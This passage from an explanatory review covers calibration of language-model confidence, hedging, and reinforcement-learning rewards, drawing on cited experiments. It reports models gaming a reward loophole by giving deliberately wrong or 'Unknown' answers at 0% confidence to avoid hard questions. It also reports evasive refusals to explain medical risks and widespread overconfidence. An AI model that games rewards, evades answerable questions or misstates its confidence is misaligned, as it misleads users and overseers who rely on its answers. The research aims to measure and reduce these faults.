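The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers and then hedges. Stated percentages, often round figures such as 50% or 75%, were the worst. The models therefore had better information about their own accuracy than they put into words. Asking for a hedge seemed to disturb this information. The average calibration error of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedge and gave examples.

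In free text, however, hedges were better calibrated than internal probabilities. The researchers gave five of the models the questions without the answer options and measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the reply. The calibration error was 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for token probabilities. The tokens in a false claim can all be probable because the sentence is fluent. This may help explain why Vardi and Sedoc's review found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, while the multiple-choice results showed the opposite.

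Neither method worked well in free text. The discrimination scores were 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for token probabilities, barely better than guessing. Some of the questions may have been hard to answer without their answer options, so ordinary questions might give better results.

Training models to follow instructions made their stated confidence better calibrated but their internal probabilities worse calibrated. Larger models were generally better calibrated. Models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages, though the difference between English and French was not significant. Differences in accuracy explained only part of this gap, so the same model's warning about calf pain may be a less reliable guide in Hindi than in English.

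### Evidence of false certainty

The free-text results are strong evidence that those models were overconfident. They were right only about a quarter of the time when they hedged. At that accuracy, even a model that always gave 0% confidence would have a calibration error of only about 0.25, so underconfidence can't explain an error of 0.49. All five were small or medium-sized open models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

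Earlier studies of other models reached similar conclusions. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. They also cite a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness, and so use few hedges.

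More hedges would not solve the problem if models put them in the wrong places. Terranova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which models often expressed confidence or doubt, but not in a way that reliably matched how certain they were. Eikema and colleagues found in the same year that models used hedging words inconsistently. If a model uses "possibly" for both likely and unlikely claims, readers can't tell from the word how likely a claim is.

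### Evidence of excessive hedging

There is less evidence about excessive hedging, and most of it is indirect. In the multiple-choice test, models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in the answer they had chosen. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so any lower confidence is too pessimistic. The test of nine models also suggests excessive hedging, since the models called precise estimates only "somewhat certain". But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that some of this caution may be appropriate, because their score penalises models that avoid extreme language about subjects such as cancer.

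They also cite a 2025 study by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, which found that models asked to explain medical probabilities were less likely to do so when the condition was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If a model has the information to explain a probability but doesn't, its answer is evasive and fails the people who may most need to understand the risk.

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, aiming to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The update was meant to correct both excessive caution and excessive firmness, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for either. In the triage test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 also often recommended a doctor too early when told to be brief and safe.

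None of this shows how often chatbots hedge needlessly in ordinary conversations. Needless hedging is harder to measure than overconfidence. Researchers can measure overconfidence with just the stated confidence and the right answer, but to call a hedge excessive, they must also know how much doubt the model's evidence justified and whether the hedge could help with a decision. They could show people the same reply with and without each caveat, then count the caveats that didn't change what people understood or did.

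### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests score a model's confidence in a single answer, so they don't measure whether it raised the right alternatives. Suppose one model tells every traveller, "I'm 85% sure it's a strain, but it could be a bruise," and another says, "I'm 85% sure it's a strain, but it could be a blood clot." If 85% of the travellers have strains, both models have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.13, although only the second mentions the dangerous alternative.

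Scoring the probabilities of all the causes would help only slightly. One version of the Brier score does this by adding up, for every cause, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it was the cause, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If the true figures are 85% for a strain, 10% for other harmless causes and 5% for a clot, a model that reports them gets an average score of 0.265. A model that leaves out the clot and gives the other harmless causes 15% gets 0.270. The difference is small because the score treats a missed clot like any other error of the same size, however much harm it does.

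Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out that the test of nine models also didn't measure whether a model acknowledges other outcomes or suggests what to do. To test directly how models handle alternatives, researchers could write some cases in which a danger is likely enough to mention and others in which it isn't. They could then count how often each model omits a danger it should have raised and how often it raises one that would only distract the user. Reporting the two counts separately would prevent a model from scoring well by mentioning blood clots to everyone.

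## Training against overconfidence and against excessive hedging

Developers can cause both false certainty and needless hedging through the replies they reward. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a question, a scoring method gives each one a reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

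### Why training rewards false certainty

For some rewards, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a rater would choose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns that preference, so the chatbot can get a higher reward for sounding sure than for being right. However, Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked down advisers who were "not sure" but not advisers who gave probabilities, so raters might object less to a ranked answer than to a blunt hedge.

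Other rewards come from automatic grading. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

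The same grading gives no credit for clarifying questions. A system that asks the traveller whether the sore calf is swollen scores zero, while one that answers "You've strained your calf" scores 0.85 on average. Adding a warning about a clot to that answer doesn't raise the score.

Models make some errors even before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But such a model may still be calibrated. Their paper reproduces OpenAI charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

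### Why penalising errors alone leads to blanket hedging

Suppose a developer responds by deducting a point for each wrong answer and giving zero for everything else. Answering "It's a strain" now loses 0.15 points on average, while answering "It could be many things" loses nothing. The model then scores best by never committing to an answer, even when its best guess is very likely to be correct.

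Keeping the point for right answers helps. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns this on average:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the major tests give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer that rises with a stated confidence threshold. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%, so the expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's chance of being correct is above the threshold. The paper wants the major tests to adopt this rule because a separate test of honesty will have little influence while all the others reward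 guessing.

However, the rule only allows a system to answer or say "I don't know". At a threshold of 90%, a system that is 85% sure of a strain should say "I don't know". That would be evasive, since the traveller could use the system's judgement.

The rule is also hard to train with. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on maths problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They put a random threshold in the prompt for each problem. The model gave fewer wrong answers, but it refused about as often whatever the threshold was. It refused too many problems even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

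They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. Another possible reason is the size of the penalty, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Its average over all thresholds has no upper limit, so until a model learns to react to the threshold, its best policy is to refuse almost everything.

### A reward that deters both

A better method is to have the model state its confidence and to penalise the squared error, as the Brier score does. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c. The error is 1 − c if the answer is right and c if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

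p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model can't avoid the first part, p(1 − p), without finding a better answer. The second part is zero when the stated confidence equals p, and grows equally fast whether the model overstates or understates its confidence. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.30 at a stated 100%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70%. A model that hedges on everything by always saying 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, even on questions where it is right 95% of the time and could have an expected penalty below 0.05 by saying so.

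But the penalty has a loophole. If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its penalty is zero, which beats 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding 1 point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes:

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

| What the model does | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Expected reward with the extra point (higher is better) |
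|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and states 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gives its best answer and states 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Gives its best answer and states 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. The reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no incentive to give a worse answer that it can be surer about.

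Models do learn to exploit the loophole when a reward allows it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about a set of passages, some of which lacked the relevant information.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
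|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the squared error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for a right answer, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Doubling the penalty reopens the loophole for any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Some replies from models trained with a loophole were just "Unknown", with 0% confidence. The models had learned from the reward to evade hard questions, including some they could have answered. The effect was also unpredictable. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems and barely changed it on another.

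### Rewards that lean one way

Squared error penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a developer may think one is worse. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize errors in one direction more heavily, while still keeping the loophole closed and giving the best expected score for honest confidence. If an answer is right 70% of the time, one of the rewards that lean towards underconfidence has an expected value 0.130 lower for stating 90% than for stating 70%, and 0.047 lower for stating 50%. With one that leans towards overconfidence, the losses are 0.018 and 0.024. With squared error, both losses are 0.040.

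In theory, a model that learned perfectly would state 70% under all three. Real models learn imperfectly, and their remaining errors were mostly in the direction that the reward penalised less. Across three small models, training only for correctness produced the most overconfidence, and overconfidence generally decreased as the rewards favoured caution more. On the easy questions in one set of maths problems, the most cautious reward led to lower accuracy (33%) than plain squared error with the extra point (51%).

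A lean towards caution lowers the stated confidence in every answer, whether the alternative is a muscle cramp or a blood clot, so it can't replace thinking about harm.

### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight passages. They removed one of the two relevant passages for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

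| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, with a discrimination score of 0.50. The squared-error penalty fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar questions, though, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

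Wu and colleagues derived the same reward differently. They stopped stating a threshold in the prompt and had the model state its confidence instead, so that users could ignore any answer below their own threshold. If all thresholds from 0% to 100% are equally common, the average reward across users is 1 point for a right answer minus the squared error. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can average over higher thresholds, which gives a different reward.

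With rules of this kind, the 4-billion-parameter model became better than some much larger ones at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers rose when a model could withhold doubtful ones. On hard maths problems, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5, if the reported log increases of 0.806 and 0.207 use natural logarithms. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The score also measures improvement over each model's own starting point, so it doesn't mean that the small model gave better answers.

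They also trained the model to mark individual claims as doubtful instead of withholding the whole reply. Deleting a doubtful step from a maths solution would make the rest impossible to follow, so they kept the text and highlighted the step. This is closer to what the traveller needs, because it shows which part of the advice to check.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar reduction in calibration error on factual questions, from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Assigning 36% confidence to every answer would score about 0.23, so the trained model wasn't just giving its average accuracy. Before training, 88.6% of the wrong answers came with more than 70% confidence, and afterwards 3.9% did.

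In a second experiment, the model was trained to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Training raised the share of wrong answers that contained a marker from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies that reached a final answer in the required format also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which may explain part of the gain. A system could respond to the marker by looking the fact up or asking the user about it.

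### Confidence that bunches at a few values

A model can be well calibrated on average even if its stated confidence varies little. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes only the outputs a model produces in training. A model that outputs "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts gets almost no feedback on "30%", even when 30% would be right.

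This bunching persisted through training. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the squared-error reward, its calibration error fell but its discrimination did not improve. The model lowered its usual confidence scores without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

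Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%.
3. The researchers pick equal numbers of answers for each target, so that low figures are as common as high ones.
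4. The model learns to state the target confidence for all of these answers, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. It also worked when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a percentage, though fine-grained percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better.

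Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measure a model's confidence from token probabilities instead of having it write a number. They reserve one token for high confidence and one for low, and measure how much more probable the model makes the first than the second. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without relying on the model to generate a better number. On maths problems, this gave users 372 possible cut-offs for ignoring an answer, compared with 15 for a model trained to state its confidence under the squared-error reward. On programming problems, the figures were 932 and 12.

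Small differences in probability matter for rare dangers. If a missed clot is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, a 5% chance justifies a visit and a 0.5% chance doesn't, so a model that calls both "5%" gives the wrong advice to the traveller whose chance is 0.5%. However, both teams measured the model's confidence in its own answer, not in dangerous alternatives. The reserved tokens would also help a traveller only if the system turned their probabilities into words or numbers.

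### Rewarding text by what a reader concludes

A percentage after an answer is easier to score than advice to a traveller, which contains several claims and may express doubt about each in a different way. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the predictions a reader makes after reading the text, rather than the words themselves. They call a model linguistically calibrated if those predictions are calibrated.

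"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, the first of which gave it practice in expressing doubt. Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs made a claim, the summary stated it with high confidence, and if 5% did, with low confidence. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself.

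The second stage was reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a program standing in for a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so it was −0.51 if that probability was 60% and −3.0 if it was 5%.

Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, made better calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from paragraphs by a model trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better. With simulated readers, the advantage also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, although the training had used only trivia.

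This comes closer than the other methods to rewarding good advice, since the model is rewarded for a phrase like "quite likely" only if readers understand it correctly. But it doesn't guarantee a readable answer. In the example biography of a racing car designer, six of the seven sentences contain an expression of confidence or doubt, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and most of these might be irrelevant to the reader's decision. Band and colleagues also suspect that their models gained some accuracy by making less precise claims, which can make advice evasive.

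Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 extension by Zhang and colleagues in which the model adds a confidence score to every sentence and earns a reward that depends on whether the sentence is true. The scores show more precisely where the doubt lies, but the method no longer measures what a reader concludes from the whole text. A reply containing only true sentences about strains would earn a high reward even if it never mentioned a clot.

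Ideally, Band and colleagues would reward a model for the quality of readers' decisions, but the results of real decisions are hard to collect. They use readers' predictions instead, because a reader with calibrated predictions can make a good decision however bad each possible mistake would be. This holds only for the questions covered in training. If none of those questions is about whether the traveller might have a clot, the reward doesn't depend on mentioning one.

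### Several hypotheses and a danger of 1%

A model can also learn to list several explanations with a confidence for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers at once. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. One test used medical cases in which more than one diagnosis could count as right.

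| Training with squared error | Right diagnoses found in three answers | First diagnosis right | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis per reply, asked three times | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Three diagnoses in one reply | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |

The lists included more of the right diagnoses and took less computing, but the first diagnosis was right less often. That is a drawback for the traveller, who also wants to know the most likely cause. On programming problems the first answer improved as well, so the drawback isn't inevitable. Prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses worked worse than training for them, and produced only 0.49 right diagnoses per list.

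The model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 100%, even on questions with missing information, where the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. In one example, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, leaving nothing for any other illness. Training did not remove this tendency. An adviser should leave some probability for causes it hasn't named.

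The reward also counts every diagnosis equally, so like the Brier score it ignores how much harm an omission does. The following derivation, which is not an experimental result, shows how little it can cost to leave out a rare danger. If a model states a probability for every possible cause, inaccurate probabilities raise the expected sum of the squared errors by:

Σ (stated probability − true probability)²

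Suppose the true chance of a clot is 1% and the model leaves it out, in effect stating 0%. The extra penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, plus another 0.0001 if the missing percentage point goes to another cause. Understating the chance of a strain by five percentage points would add 0.0025, which is 25 times the 0.0001 penalty for leaving out the clot. Training would therefore do far more to correct a slightly wrong figure for strains than to keep the clot in the answer.

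The averaging argument by Wu and colleagues explains why the penalty is so small. Squared error treats all thresholds for acting as equally common, and the omission misleads only people who would act on a risk below 1%. Few people have a threshold that low for most decisions, but many do when the risk is of a deadly and treatable illness.

A logarithmic penalty is more sensitive to omissions. Stating 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds about 0.036 to the expected penalty, over 300 times the squared-error figure. But the penalty is the same whether the neglected cause is a clot or a rare kind of cramp, so it doesn't measure harm either. It can also reopen the loophole that rewards deliberately wrong answers. Tan and colleagues calculate that if a right answer earns 1 point and the full logarithmic penalty applies, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the chance of being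 right is below about 65%.

Developers therefore have to add the harm separately, and the obvious way of doing so goes wrong. Suppose they multiply the penalty by 100 when there is a clot and leave it alone when there isn't. The best probability to state is then:

100p / (100p + 1 − p)

If the true chance of a clot is 1%, the model would minimize its expected penalty by reporting about 50%, so the reward would teach it to frighten everyone. Multiplying the clot's penalty by 100 whether or not there is a clot avoids this, because reporting the true probability still gives the lowest expected penalty. Leaving out the clot now adds 0.01 to that penalty instead of 0.0001.

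Another option is to score the probabilities for honesty and the advice for its consequences. Suppose a needless visit to the doctor counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed clot as a loss of 200. If a traveller has a 1% chance of a clot, the expected loss is 2 units for staying at home and 0.99 for seeing a doctor. Advice to rest, with no mention of a clot, therefore adds about 1 unit of expected loss. This method rewards honest probabilities and makes the judgement about harm explicit, so people can disagree with it.

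### Training a model to ask first

All the rewards described so far score a finished answer. To train a model to ask questions that distinguish between hypotheses, a developer could let it ask, supply the user's reply, and score only the final answer. A small penalty for each question would stop the model from asking endlessly. This too is a derivation and has not been tested.

In the first calf example, 5% of travellers have a clot, and swelling occurs in 70% of clots and 10% of other complaints. Asking about swelling lowers the expected squared error for the clot from 0.0475 to 0.0403. That reduction of 0.007 is so small that almost any penalty for taking up the traveller's time would cancel it.

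Scoring the consequences gives a different result. If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed clot as 10, the best policy without asking the question is for every traveller to stay at home, with an average harm of 0.5 units. With the question, the 13% of travellers who have a swollen calf see a doctor and the rest stay at home, which lowers the average to 0.245 units. The question therefore reduces harm by about a quarter of a needless visit, which far outweighs the few seconds it takes to answer.

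Such a reward would also discourage the anchoring that Srirag and colleagues observed, since a model that asked about swelling and then ignored the answer would lose reward for asking and gain none from the answer. The user's replies are hard to supply during training. Using a language model to play the patient is inexpensive, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predict how real people behave, so a chatbot trained only with them might learn to ask questions that real patients misunderstand.

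### Whether the training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every complaint users will bring, so calibration has to carry over to new subjects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of general questions.

| Training on maths | Calibration error on maths | Calibration error on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 |
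| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| The same, after practice with the whole scale | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Calibration carried over, but only partly. Even with the best of these methods, the error was about twice as large on general questions as on maths. Training for correctness alone worsened the model's calibration on general questions, as it had in the 2025 experiments by Damani and colleagues.

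How well calibration carries over to another subject depends on which subject the model was trained on. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a model trained with squared error on programming had a calibration error of 0.170 on maths, close to the 0.159 of a model trained on maths. But the model trained on maths had an error of 0.228 on programming, compared with 0.075 for the one trained on programming. A developer therefore can't assume that success in one unfamiliar subject predicts success in another.

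Wu and colleagues found that their small model, trained only on maths, was about as well calibrated on short factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it got far fewer of them right. The ability to judge when an answer is likely to be wrong may therefore be partly separate from knowledge of the subject. But these tests used questions with answers that a program could check, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They also did not measure how well a model decides which doubts are worth mentioning, as it must when giving advice about a sore calf.

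Learning from examples without reinforcement learning seems to carry over less well to unfamiliar questions. When Wang and colleagues used only the practice stage, the calibration error on general questions fell from 0.469 to 0.255, meaning the model was less overconfident. But discrimination also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.
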